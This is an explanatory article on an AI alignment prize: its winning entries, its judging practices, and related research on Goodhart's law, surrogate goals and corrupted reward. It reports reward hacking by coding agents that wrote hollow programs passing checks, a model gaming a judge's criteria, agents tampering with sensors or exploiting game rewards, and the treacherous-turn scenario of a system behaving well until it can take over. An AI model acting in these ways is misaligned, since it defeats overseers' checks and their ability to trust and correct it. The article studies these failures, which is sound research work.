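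Light-tailed noise alone would not produce a fall like this. Yang and colleagues suspected that the model had learned shortcuts, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy a criterion like "well-organized". This would be the causal form, since the summary raises the score without improving the answer. The extremal form probably contributed too, because training had moved the model towards answers that the weaker judge was bad at marking. The stronger judge may also have made mistakes. These might explain why the two scores moved apart if they changed as the model changed, but a constant bias could not.

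The researchers then dropped about half of the criteria at random at each step, so that no shortcut would work every time. This raised the stronger judge's average late in training on the science questions from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent, though the score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak. Gui and colleagues may have found failures to be rare because picking the best of 32 answers doesn't change the model, while hundreds of training steps can change it a lot.

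### Criticism and revision

One LessWrong user argued that the regressional form isn't an example of Goodhart's law at all. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability among people of average height, but it may be no worse a guide among tall people, so it is still as good a measure as it was. The objection is fair if the law is about measures that get worse when people optimize for them. But it is useful to distinguish a proxy that Improves the goal less than expected from one that ends up harming it, and Gao and colleagues relied on this distinction to interpret their curves.

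The same user found the adversarial category too broad, and pointed out that Garrabrant had defined it by the agents involved and the others by statistics. Manheim and Garrabrant had partly conceded this by describing adversaries who cause failures of the other kinds. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) goes further and separates the mechanism of a failure from the intention behind it. The mechanisms are the regressional and extremal forms, tampering by the agent, and outside changes that alter the relationship between proxy and goal. Any of them can result from an honest attempt to optimise the proxy or from deliberate exploitation.

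People still use the original four categories, though the boundaries between them have blurred. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* covers 2,243 recorded runs in which coding agents wrote hollow programs that passed the checks, and classes them as extremal. They could equally be causal. Garrabrant's test was whether the failure would go away if people only selected for a high proxy value. Among programs written by people who were trying to make them work, passing the checks would probably still be a good sign.

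## Round one's five other winners

The other five winners received $2,000 each. Tobias Baumann and Caspar Oesterheld worked at the Foundational Research Institute, Vanessa Kosoy was at MIRI, and Alex Mennen and John Maxwell had no affiliation. Several of their entries were about an agent's dealings with others, such as a blackmailer, an advisor or the overseer who scores its work.

### Surrogate goals

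An AI system that controls valuable resources is a likely target for extortion, since another agent could threaten to harm something its owners care about unless the system hands some of them over. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposed giving the system an extra goal that matters to nobody, so that extortionists threaten that goal instead. In his example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her. She changes her utility function so that she also strongly wants no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across to exist. Bob can then demand money by threatening to make the sphere instead of threatening her life.

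Suppose that Bob demands 50, that Alice counts the harm he threatens as a loss of 200, and that either threat costs him 10 to carry out. The payoffs by Alice's original goals are then:

| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pays | −50 | +50 |
| Alice refuses and Bob harms her | −200 | −10 |
| Alice refuses and Bob makes the sphere | 0 | −10 |

If Alice pays nine times out of ten and Bob always carries out his threat when she refuses, she loses 65 on average and he gains 44 when he threatens her life. When he threatens the sphere, he still gains 44, but she loses only 45. She loses as much money to extortion as before, and is better off only in the one time in ten when she refuses. She could instead have vowed never to pay. She would then lose nothing if Bob believed her and left her alone, but 200 if he didn't and carried out his threat.

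The example depends on the sphere costing Bob exactly as much as violence would. Baumann thought a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If the sphere is cheaper or carries less legal risk, Alice will face more extortion. If the goal makes extortion less profitable, Bob has a reason to punish Alice for adopting it by attacking what she originally cared about. The balance could also shift later if, for example, better mining made platinum cheap.

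The surrogate goal also has to leave Alice's behavior unchanged when nobody is making threats. A sphere of that exact size almost never occurs by accident, so she can normally ignore the goal. She could also make it take effect only under threat, but reliably telling threats from ordinary offers of trade is difficult. The surrogate should have little to do with her original goal. If Alice chose "prevent murder" as her surrogate, a single death threat would target both.

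Another difficulty is that Bob must believe Alice's goals have changed. If he thinks she is bluffing, he will threaten her life as before. Convincing him is hard because once Alice does dread platinum spheres, she has a reason to hide it. Baumann suggested announcing the change before making it. He also hoped that AI systems might be able to verify each other's goals by running faithful simulations, or that designers could build in the surrogate goal from the start.

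Eliezer Yudkowsky had independently thought of something similar and concluded that it would fail. An agent that now cares about spheres has the same reason as before to protect what it cares about, so it might adopt a second surrogate goal to shield the first, or delete the first. Baumann replied that the agent could also care about keeping its new values, but admitted that it was unclear how to build this in. He thought the problem would not arise for an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance, because it could decide to react to sphere threats as if they mattered without changing its values.

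Baumann's follow-up, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, added private information as an obstacle. Usually at least one side doesn't know exactly how attractive the different threats are, which makes it hard to choose a surrogate that leaves the threatener's incentives unchanged.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Of the five entries, Baumann's has probably had the most visible follow-up work. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, by the Center on Long-Term Risk (formerly the Foundational Research Institute), Oesterheld had proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in his post. Oesterheld then developed a more general version with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call one "safe"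 if it is certain to do so however the parties would otherwise have played.

In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide what to do. If both send an army to claim it, they fight a war and get −3 each. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other, which only defends its borders, gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1. The countries could also send their leaders without armies to make the claim. If both leaders claim the desert, they do no damage and each country gets 1. But a country without an army loses 5 if the other has one.

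The two parliaments can agree to send no armies, and tell their commissions to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face a choice with the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands they would have made with armies. If those demands would have led to war, they now lead to two leaders shouting at each other in a desert. Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, because otherwise a country could keep its army and invade.

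In one equilibrium of the original game, each country sends its army a quarter of the time. This leads to war one time in sixteen, and each country gets 0.75 on average. With the new instructions, each would get 1. The parliaments do not need to know these odds. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume only that the commissions never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way.

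Agreeing to such a scheme may still not be in each side's interest. A parliament that no longer fears war might appoint a more aggressive commission, and the other parliament could foresee this and refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as an open problem in its research agenda. It also worries that developers could close off the option by accident, for example by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval, even if no human is left to ask. Its two main examples of *safe Pareto improvements* are surrogate goals and an agreement to simulate a war and honour the result, for which it mentions single combat as a historical precedent. The second kind relies on renegotiation, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes for computer programs that act on behalf of their owners. When the programs'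 original choices would lead to a wasteful outcome, they switch to one that is at least as good for everyone.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let the players pay each other, which makes more improvements possible. One of their examples is a version of Chicken, in which two players each dare or swerve. If both dare, they get −9 each, and if both swerve, 3 each. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other 1. Player 2 can also concede, but would never normally do so. Conceding gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing.

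The players agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and that what they write will determine what they do. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which both dare with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each. If only Player 1 writes "dare", Player 2 concedes and Player 1 hands over 3, so Player 1 gets 5 and Player 2 gets 3. Every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, which preserves the players' incentives and makes no outcome worse for either player. In experiments with randomly generated games, such payments allowed improvements far more often than earlier methods did.

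Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to build surrogate goals into language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the user, for instance by threatening to spend $100 on negative advertising unless the user leaves a market. In the surrogate version, the person threatens to burn $100 instead. They wanted the model to give in to the second threat exactly as often as it had given in to the first.

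Explaining the idea in a prompt worked badly. Training a model on suitable responses worked best, closely followed by a three-step method in which the model decides whether a threat is a surrogate, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version in a fresh context. Nothing in that context shows that the real threat was harmless, so the model can't refuse for that reason. The three-step method also had fewer side effects. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, and this method changed the model's behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models.

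The results come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models that were already old when the paper appeared. Some of these models needed instructions not to give in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas. The experiments also tested only the target of the threat, so they don't show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal, which is necessary for the idea to work.

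### Being legible to other agents

One of Mennen's two entries dealt with the similar problem of how one agent can make its reasoning clear enough for another to rely on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate (3 each, in Oesterheld and Conitzer's version) than if they both defect (2 each). If the players are programs that can read each other's code, each can follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Both then cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another rule.

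This works only if the programs match exactly. If they differ, each has to reason about how the other reasons, and one may use methods that the other can't show to be reliable. Mennen suggested that, for any decision an agent wants the other to trust, it could commit to a weaker system of reasoning that the other can prove sound. The agent couldn't then use conclusions that only its stronger system can reach, and the other would still need a way to check that it had kept to the weaker one. Mowshowitz and colleagues called this a "neat way of thinking about some decision theory problems".

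### Which decision theory an AI system follows

Decision theorists disagree about what to do in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first described in print in 1969. A clear box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains $1 million or nothing. You can take only the closed box or take both. A predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time has already predicted your choice. If it predicted that you would take only the closed box, it put the million inside. If it predicted that you would take both, it left the closed box empty.

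*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action you would be most pleased to learn you had taken. People who take one box get 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 on average, while people who take both get 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so this theory recommends taking one. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the action causes. The choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and taking both always adds $1,000, so it recommends taking both.

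Oesterheld's post and paper examined which decision theory an AI system would end up following, given how its designers built it, whereas most of the literature is about which theory is right. His entry covered agents that learn from rewards and agents that follow a betting market.

Robin Hanson invented *futarchy*, a system of government in which betting markets choose policies. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* illustrates it with a Tesla board considering whether to fire Elon Musk. In one market, people bet on the share price in six months, and the bets count only if the board fires him. In a second market, the bets count only if he stays. The board then chooses the option with the higher price. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* credits Oesterheld with pointing out in 2017 that this procedure follows evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, traders would price the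 one-box market at about $900,000 and the two-box market at about $101,000, because those are the average payoffs when the bets count. An agent that followed the prices would take one box, even if all the traders were causal decision theorists.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* had raised the difficulty before Oesterheld, using a story about a presidential election to argue that such markets don't estimate what a decision would cause. Hanson accepts that this can happen but thinks it is rare when the market itself makes the decision. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* disputes this with the example of a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that the market would approve such a waste only in good times, they will expect prosperity if the bull gets built. That expectation raises the price conditional on building it, so the market approves the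 bull even though it does slight harm.

Hanson has suggested deciding a small share of cases at random, but randomising 5 per cent of them reduces the misleading correlation by only 5 per cent. The question has become somewhat more practical since 2017. In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson reports that the MetaDAO, a cryptocurrency organisation, had been using futarchy for key decisions for about a year.

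*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) is about *approval-directed agents*, which try to get the highest possible score from an overseer. The overseer might be a person or a program, and it stands for the reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards it receives. Oesterheld assumed that the overseer scores each action by the utility it expects under the designer's utility function U. An overseer that uses evidential decision theory computes E[U | a], the expected utility given that the agent took action a. One that uses causal decision theory computes E[U | do(a)], the expected utility if someone had set the action to a from outside. The agent also has its own decision theory, which may conflict with the overseer's.

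Which of them prevails depends on what the overseer sees before giving the score. Applied to Newcomb's problem, the result is:

| The overseer sees | The overseer is | An evidential agent takes | A causal agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | Evidential or causal | One box | Both boxes |
| Only the choice | Evidential | One box | One box |
| Only the choice | Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes |

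If the overseer sees the money, the score depends only on the amount, and the agent pursues the money using its own decision theory. If the overseer sees only the choice, an evidential overseer gives 900,000 points for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Even a causal agent then takes one box, because its choice causes the score.

Oesterheld concluded that designers who want the overseer's theory to prevail should have the overseer give the score before it learns the outcome. This makes the score less accurate and may slow learning. His proof covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, but not cases where two agents' choices match because they run the same code. The journal *Synthese* received the paper on 17 January 2018, two days after the prize announcement, and published it in 2019.

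The paper left open which theory ordinary learning algorithms follow. Oesterheld's *Doing what has worked well in the past* (2018) showed that an agent that repeats whatever has gone well before ends up following evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, it would learn to take one box because it gets rich when it does. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, which Oesterheld later wrote with James Bell, Linda Linsefors and Joar Skalse, gave a more complicated answer for algorithms that learn a value for each action and favour the actions with high values. It showed that these algorithms can settle only on a policy whose actions are best given that the agent follows that policy. In some environments no optimal policy meets this condition, and in others the algorithm never settles.

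### Handing risky choices to an advisor

Most learning algorithms find out what works by trying things. This is dangerous when the environment contains a *trap*, a mistake from which the agent can never recover. Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming there are no traps, or that the environment resets after each attempt. In Kosoy's posts, the agent instead hands the choice to an advisor whenever it is unsure.

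Theorists often measure a learning algorithm by its *regret*, the gap between the total reward the best possible policy would be expected to earn over t rounds and the algorithm's own expected total. A *regret bound* is a proven limit on this gap. A useful bound grows more slowly than t, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Suppose a machine has three buttons. One gives a reward of 1 each time, one does nothing, and one breaks the machine so that it never gives a reward again. The agent knows which button does nothing but can't tell the other two apart. If it guesses, it has an even chance of breaking the machine at once, so its expected regret after t presses is t/2. If it keeps pressing the button that does nothing, its regret is t. Either way, it loses at least half of the possible reward on average, however long it plays.

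With an advisor who knows the machine, the agent can instead let the advisor press the buttons for a while, see which one the advisor uses, and then take over. If the reward lost by learning this way grew with the two-thirds power of the number of rounds, the agent would lose about 100 rounds' reward in 1,000 rounds, or 10 per cent, but only 10,000 in a million, or 1 per cent.

Kosoy proved that regret grows more slowly than t under certain assumptions about the advisor. In the first version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent knew neither the environment nor the reward, and the advisor knew both. The advisor had to be more likely to take the best action than any other. In the three-button example, its preference for the button that gave a reward could be very slight, but its chance of pressing the trap had to shrink faster than e^(−t^(2/3)) as t grew. At 1,000 rounds,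 that expression is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* let the agent see the reward. The advisor still had to avoid traps but had to take a best action only some of the time. Kosoy published both posts before the prize opened and won for continuing the work.

One reader objected that an agent with any fixed chance p of falling into a trap has a regret of at least about pt, which grows in proportion to t. Kosoy answered that the agent knows in advance how many rounds it will play and can be more careful when there are more, so p shrinks as the number of rounds grows. In a comment on Kosoy's later post, Michael Cohen suspected that the result held only where the agent can get from any state to any other, which would rule out traps. He based this on an assumption that every state can be reached from the starting point. But that assumption allows traps,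 since the agent may be able to reach a state from the starting point but not leave it.

The assumptions about the advisor are harder to defend. A person may know which actions to avoid in familiar situations, but a very capable agent could face choices that no human has met before. Another reader asked why an advisor should be expected to recognise catastrophic actions in those cases. Kosoy suggested stating the conditions in terms of what the advisor believes. The agent would then do as well as possible according to the advisor's beliefs, so building it would be the advisor's best strategy, but it would also share the advisor's mistakes.

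*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound that requires neither resets nor an environment free of traps. Its algorithm is a variant of posterior sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis about the world at random, favoring likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2019), Kosoy was to present the work at a safety workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Kosoy, who won again in later rounds, went on to develop the approach into "timeline-driven" delegative learning. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* pointed out that one version still depended on people behaving well in certain ways, such as accurately estimating their chances of success.

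### Learning goals and concepts

Mennen's other entry was about learning the goals of simple agents. He said in a reply under Mowshowitz and colleagues' announcement that the idea had come to him in 2017 at AI Summer Fellows, a programme for people new to the field. He first thought about learning the concepts an agent has been trained to recognise, and later about learning the rules of a game from an agent that plays it. Simple agents are a sensible place to start because people can check the answer. If a system infers from a draughts program's play that the aim is to lose pieces, its designers will know it is wrong.

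It is much less clear how to extend the method to people. A program that keeps losing at draughts may be a poor player trying to win or an excellent one trying to lose, and its moves alone don't show which. One entrant in the next round submitted a proof that the same problem applies to human behaviour in general, so an observer can't work out people's goals without some assumption about how they fall short of them. The designers of a draughts program can supply that assumption because they know how they trained it. The judges thought Mennen's idea was "a potentially good step for real world AI alignment", which seems about right for a method that did not yet deal with this difficulty.

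Maxwell's "Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration" was about the concepts people would need to express a goal to an AI system. An *ontology* here is a system's way of dividing the world into things and kinds of things. The cleaning robot's designers can't tell it not to break vases unless it has a concept of a vase, and writing out such concepts by hand is hopeless for anything as complicated as human welfare. Maxwell proposed that the AI system generate its own ontology, which people could then use to tell it what they want.

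The obvious risk is again what Garrabrant calls extremal Goodhart. The system's concept may match the human one in every familiar case but differ from it in unfamiliar ones.

The judges wrote that they weren't "fans of John's overall proposal", but they found the accompanying philosophical ideas intriguing. They didn't specify which ideas. Maxwell also had an exchange with Slepnev about method. Unlike Baumann's entry, neither Maxwell's nor Mennen's seems to have grown into a line of research with its own literature.

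## How the judges read, answered and chose

In the first round, the judges had about two weeks to read more than 40 entries, or about three a day. In the second round, they had another two weeks to read 37 entries, including the 67-page paper that won first prize.

The judges published no scores, shortlist or marking scheme, so the evidence for how they chose comes from their comments and the short reasons they gave for most awards. The organisers, Mowshowitz and Slepnev, announced that Christiano would make the final judgment in round one, and the same rule applied in round two. They opened round three "largely under the same rules" but did not say who would decide. All three signed the first results. Only the organisers signed those of the other three rounds, which mention Christiano as the funder. He may have stepped back from judging, but the signatures are weak evidence for this, since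 he did not sign round two's results either, when the rules still gave him the final judgment.

After round two, one reader defended the judges' vague criteria, writing that a prize should have only the rules it needs for basic logistics and that "the rest should be illegible". The reader's reason was Goodhart's law. If the judges had announced that they gave credit for mathematical proofs, they would have received more proofs, including some about nothing important. But vague criteria also made entrants guess what the judges wanted, and nobody outside could check whether the judges were consistent. When a participant asked for comments on all the losing entries, someone answered that reading the winning entries in detail was one of the best ways to learn what might succeed.

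### Feedback by email

Slepnev wrote many of the feedback emails to entrants himself, and said he had learned a lot from some of the exchanges. The organisers warned that they might not keep up if they received too many entries. One second-round entrant hoped to be "early enough this time" to hear back before the round closed. Another, who signed as Roland, had noticed that people who ask for feedback are more likely to get it, and asked for comments on anything he had ever written or would write.

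Comments from other readers were harder to get. A first-round winner, apparently Maxwell, wrote that a comment offering a different perspective could be almost more rewarding than money. One reader admitted to not commenting because the entries were so long and serious that a useful reply seemed to need more than a lunch break. One of the judges then sent the winner more feedback, but recommended getting other people's opinions too. Some entrants probably got no detailed response except an email from Slepnev.

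### The black-box post

Slepnev found that he was mostly giving the same advice with small variations, so in January 2018 he posted it on LessWrong as *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research*. He compared alignment research to building a bridge across a river. The near bank has building materials such as mathematics, physics and computer science, which people understand and know how to make things from. The far bank has desire, empathy, comprehension and respect, which would be very useful for the bridge. People imagine they understand these too, but nobody knows how they work inside, so from a distance they are black boxes. To reach them, researchers would first have to build the bridge from their own side.

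A proposal to give an AI system empathy so that it will treat people well describes a desired result but gives a programmer nothing to program, even though a system with empathy may be safe.

Machine learning seems to offer a way round this, because developers could train a neural network to imitate human values without finding out how those values work. Slepnev thought it would be wrong to bet the future on such an imitation, even one that had passed many tests, and gave three examples of what could go wrong. *Adversarial examples* are inputs, such as pictures, that a network misclassifies because someone has altered them in ways people hardly notice. A network can therefore agree with people on ordinary inputs and still fail on ones that someone has searched for. In a *treacherous turn*, the danger in Garrabrant's adversarial example, a system behaves well only until it is powerful enough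 to take over. A *nonsentient upload* would be a computer copy of a person that acts like the original but experiences nothing. No test of behaviour would detect this, although it might matter more than anything else about the copy. Slepnev concluded that people need to understand the original well enough to make sure that the copy behaves similarly "based on the right reasons".

He said that Yudkowsky had made the same point more eloquently a decade earlier. A LessWrong moderator didn't mind the repetition, calling it "a successful replication study", and promoted the post partly because Slepnev had reached the same conclusion after reading a lot of proposals.

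One comment under the post shows what Slepnev was warning about. The commenter argued that most of the black boxes are simple, since desiring a spoon means wanting it for stirring coffee, and having empathy means putting yourself in another person's place. If a robot is tempted to steal a faster processor, the commenter said, people can explain that the owner or the police will probably come and hurt it. But defining desire as wanting doesn't help a programmer who doesn't know how to build either. And a robot that is honest only because it fears the police has no reason to be honest when it is sure nobody will find out.

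### Maxwell's reply

Maxwell, whose entry had proposed that an AI system generate its own concepts, defended designs with unfinished parts. Software developers who work from the bottom up build components first, and may build some that the final design doesn't need. Those who work from the top down start with a vague idea of the whole and divide it into slightly less vague parts, but they may plan around components that turn out to be impossible. Maxwell wanted people to use both approaches.

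He used adversarial examples to explain why. He was glad that OpenAI was working on them, but he also wanted someone to ask whether people could build an aligned AI system if that work succeeded, and what else they would need if they couldn't. The answers would help researchers judge how valuable the work was compared with other research. He thought a prize was well suited to questions like these, since academic journals already published bottom-up research.

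To a software architect at an early stage, Maxwell wrote, it is not very interesting to hear that a component is unspecified, because all of them are. He suggested better objections:

- The system would not do what people need even if someone built it as described.
- Nobody can see how to make a certain component secure.
- Nobody can build a certain component, or it looks at least as hard to build as the whole system.

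Even the last of these needn't be fatal. A competent architect singles out a component because it seems at least slightly easier than the whole project, so if a critic disagrees, the component is worth discussing. Reducing an impossible problem to several extremely difficult ones would be progress. It would be better still if the parts were likely to become available before human-level AI, because people could then work on them first.

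Slepnev replied that software development was a poor metaphor. He gave the example of Ron Jeffries, a programmer who tried to write a Sudoku solver using "extreme programming", a method of building software in small, tested steps. Jeffries didn't know about backtracking search, in which a program fills in digits until it reaches a contradiction, then goes back and tries another digit. He struggled for a few weeks and gave up. Slepnev preferred to compare alignment to fundamental science, where people build understanding one step at a time. He suggested telling contestants to "advance the frontier of understanding by one inch" and not to try to solve the whole problem at once.

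He also applied this test to Maxwell's entry. He wrote that the entry began with several such steps but then spent many pages on a software design that taught him nothing about alignment, even after he read it carefully. The judges probably awarded the prize money for the opening, which helps to explain their odd praise for an entry whose overall proposal they disliked.

Maxwell was willing to drop the metaphor, but he stood by his argument. Scientists reason forward from what is known, while engineers reason backward from what is wanted. He thought basic research could end up anywhere without some backward reasoning.

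### Who had the better of it

The Sudoku story fits Slepnev's advice poorly. Extreme programming involves little design in advance, so Jeffries failed while taking small steps, which is closer to Slepnev's advice than to Maxwell's. Jeffries lacked an idea that other people already had, backtracking search. In alignment nobody had an equivalent idea, and this does favour Slepnev, since an architect can't include a part that nobody has thought of.

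Maxwell was right that a missing part is not a sufficient objection, and several winning entries had missing parts. Garrabrant never describes the true goal V in his taxonomy, and Kosoy leaves open how the advisor in her proofs makes decisions. But she specifies how the advisor must behave, such as by avoiding traps, and uses this to derive a limit on the agent's losses. Her assumptions are precise enough for readers to dispute, unlike any in a design with a box marked "empathy". Such a design would also fail by Maxwell's own standards, because a machine that understood people that well would be most of the solution.

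On imitation, Maxwell responded to the problem of the treacherous turn by imagining a black box that agrees exactly with people about which worlds are valuable. An AI system that used it might seize control of civilisation, but would then steer it where people wanted to go. This is true by definition, but it doesn't address Slepnev's worry. Testers can compare the box with human judgement only in the cases they think of, and a powerful system could bring about situations they hadn't considered.

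Other readers took positions between the two. One doubted that anyone could ever write down a full theory of human values, and asked whether a proof about the learning algorithm might be enough, even if nobody could read what the network had learned. Another distinguished black boxes whose behaviour people have good grounds to predict from those they can hardly reason about, and thought Slepnev had meant only the second kind. This reader's example of the first kind was HCH, an idea of Christiano's in which a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same. Slepnev agreed that such guarantees were possible, but thought they would be very hard to get.

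Christiano, the prize's final judge, could hardly have ruled them out, because his own research in 2017 involved training a system on people's ratings as a learned stand-in for human judgement.

### Reasons for the awards

The judges explained their choices in a sentence or two each, except in round four, when Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave only names and titles. The reasons from round two fit the one-inch standard well. Mowshowitz and Slepnev praised the rigour of the winning paper, by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, on how a learning agent's goals can go wrong. They called each of the posts that won Garrabrant second prize "a small but noticeable step forward". Armstrong won third prize partly for being productive, as he had found many ways in which human values are unclear and had suggested workarounds. They said Alex Zhu's posts framed several problems well and led to "a surprising amount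 of good discussion".

An award for good discussion depends partly on who happens to reply, but the replies are evidence that readers found the work useful, which the judges could not get from the text alone. The award probably helped people who posted early on LessWrong, where a discussion had time to develop, but did not help anyone who submitted a paper on the last day.

The rules asked for novel ideas, but the judges interpreted this generously. They liked Everitt and Hutter's paper partly because it brought together a lot of earlier work, and they gave the first round's top prize to a new classification of a well-known law. In round three, one entrant worried that the judges might see a series of posts on learning reward functions as old ideas in new words, and pointed out which results were new, but the posts did not win.

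Kosoy won that round with a research agenda. Mowshowitz and Slepnev found it much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic, but they cared most that it explained why she was working on her chosen problems, concretely enough for others to disagree. Maxwell had asked for something very similar when he wanted researchers to reason backward from the goal. The judges seem not to have objected to that kind of reasoning when it led to problems someone could start working on.

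### Setting the prize money afterwards

The judges paid more than the announced minimum in three of the four rounds, and decided on the increases after reading the entries.

| Round | Entries | Prizes | Minimum pool | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Over 40 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Two | 37 | 5 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Three | From 12 participants | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Four | 10 | 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

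Round four had about a quarter as many entries as round two, but the judges gave out $5,000 more and awarded prizes to four entries in ten. They must have thought the standard was high, though without their reasons it is hard to say what impressed them.

With the extra money, the judges could avoid some difficult choices. In round one they could pay all five runners-up $2,000 each without having to rank them, and in round four they gave two first prizes and two second prizes. But money added after a deadline can't encourage anyone to write the entries it rewards. It can only raise hopes for the next round, and Mowshowitz used it that way in March 2018, when he told readers that the judges had tripled the pool once and would love to have reason to do it again.

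### Blog posts and bundles

The judges compared blog posts directly with academic papers. In round two a paper came first and posts took the other four places. Mowshowitz argued that many of the best ideas appear on people's own sites, and that one of the prize's main aims was to give such work more prestige. Readers mostly agreed. One described papers as, on average, less convenient and worse-written blog posts, and another pointed out that Alan Turing's paper on whether machines can think has a playful opening that would suit a blog. A third replied that peer review might still be useful, especially at a selective journal. This is a fair point about mathematical work, since no referee had checked the theorems in Kosoy's post when it was entered, and the judges had two weeks to review them along with everything else.

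The judges were also flexible about what counted as one piece of work. They gave Armstrong his prize for one named post and his other LessWrong posts from the same round. Garrabrant had offered four posts and let the judges choose, because readers had voted least for the ones he thought most important. He wondered whether important ideas are harder to get across, or whether he preferred whatever was new to him. A reader who had voted for three of the four explained that the fourth gave advice, which the reader doubted, while each of the others only "stakes out conceptual ground", which is easier to endorse. The judges may have had the same bias, since they often rewarded a good way of framing a problem.

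Paying for bundles favoured people who were already writing a lot. Someone with a job elsewhere and one good post had to compete with several months of a full-time researcher's output, at least until the organisers began asking for a single entry in round four.

### The missing list of entries

In round three, Garrabrant asked that, if he won, the judges name only those of his posts they most wanted people to read, because one post named alone would get more attention than each of three named together. This was also the organisers' reason for not promising a full list of entries.

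One reader had already asked for a labelled list instead, and after round two someone suggested an archive page for past rounds. A list separate from the announcement would have taken little attention away from the winners. It would also have let outsiders compare the winning and losing entries, which is the most direct way to check a subjective judgment. The rules already required entrants to publish their work, so a full list would have revealed only who had lost.

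## Round two's first prize, on corrupted reward

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter won the second round's first prize of $5,000 in April 2018 for *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018). Everitt worked at the Australian National University and DeepMind. Hutter, also at the university, had earlier devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no computer could run. The paper diagrams everything a reinforcement learning agent could influence, including its own parts. For each item, Everitt and Hutter asked whether it could be wrong from the start and whether the agent could change it in a way nobody intended.

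### An agent that uses its whole history

In the cleaning robot's Markov decision process, the robot knows which state it is in. Everitt and Hutter's agent instead gets an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action, and has to infer the state of the world from its whole history of actions, observations and rewards.

The agent starts with weighted hypotheses about how the world works and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose a robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that the cat spills litter every night and that it spills litter one night in four. After one night with litter on the floor, the weight on "every night" rises to 80 per cent, and after a second it rises to 94 per cent. The agent then follows the policy with the highest expected utility across all its hypotheses. For an ordinary reinforcement learner, utility is the sum of its rewards, with later ones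 counting for less.

No real system reasons this well, but Everitt and Hutter expected agents to get closer to the ideal as they became more intelligent. They also treated the agent as part of the world, so an accident or one of its own actions could change its later policy.

They defined misalignment as the expected gap between two utility functions:

misalignment = E[ |u(h) − ũ(h)| ]

Here h is the history that results when the agent follows its actual policy in the real world. The agent's own utility for that history is ũ(h), and u(h) is its designers' utility, averaged over the states of the world that could lie behind the history. Everitt and Hutter rescaled both functions to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then proved that

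designers' expected utility ≥ agent's expected utility − misalignment

If an agent scores 1.5 on its own utility function and the misalignment is 0.2, its designers can expect at least 1.3. If the misalignment is 3, they are guaranteed only −1.5. A badly misaligned agent may still be useful if it is too weak to pursue its own utility function very far, and Everitt and Hutter thought most AI systems at the time were like this.

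A reader who posted detailed notes under the prize announcement pointed out that an agent and a human who agreed on the best policy could still count as misaligned if their utilities had different standard deviations. The rescaling in the revised version of June 2018 fixes this. The reader also noted that the definition covers only one policy, which is still a weakness. A robot whose policy never leads it to cover its lens may have zero misalignment, even though covering the lens would score higher by its own utility function.

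### Ways for the reward to go wrong

In the paper's simplest set-up, the designers write a *reward function*, a rule that turns observations into rewards, before switching the agent on.

A badly specified reward function is wrong before the agent does anything, even if it works exactly as its programmers wrote it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent got more reward by going round in a small circle and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race. In RoadRunner, an agent got itself killed at the end of the first level to avoid playing the harder second one.

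A corrupted sensor gives the reward function false input, for example when the cleaning robot covers its camera lens. The robot may not have to touch the sensor, since it can point the camera at a clean part of the room. In the extreme case, an agent builds a "delusion box" around itself and controls everything it observes.

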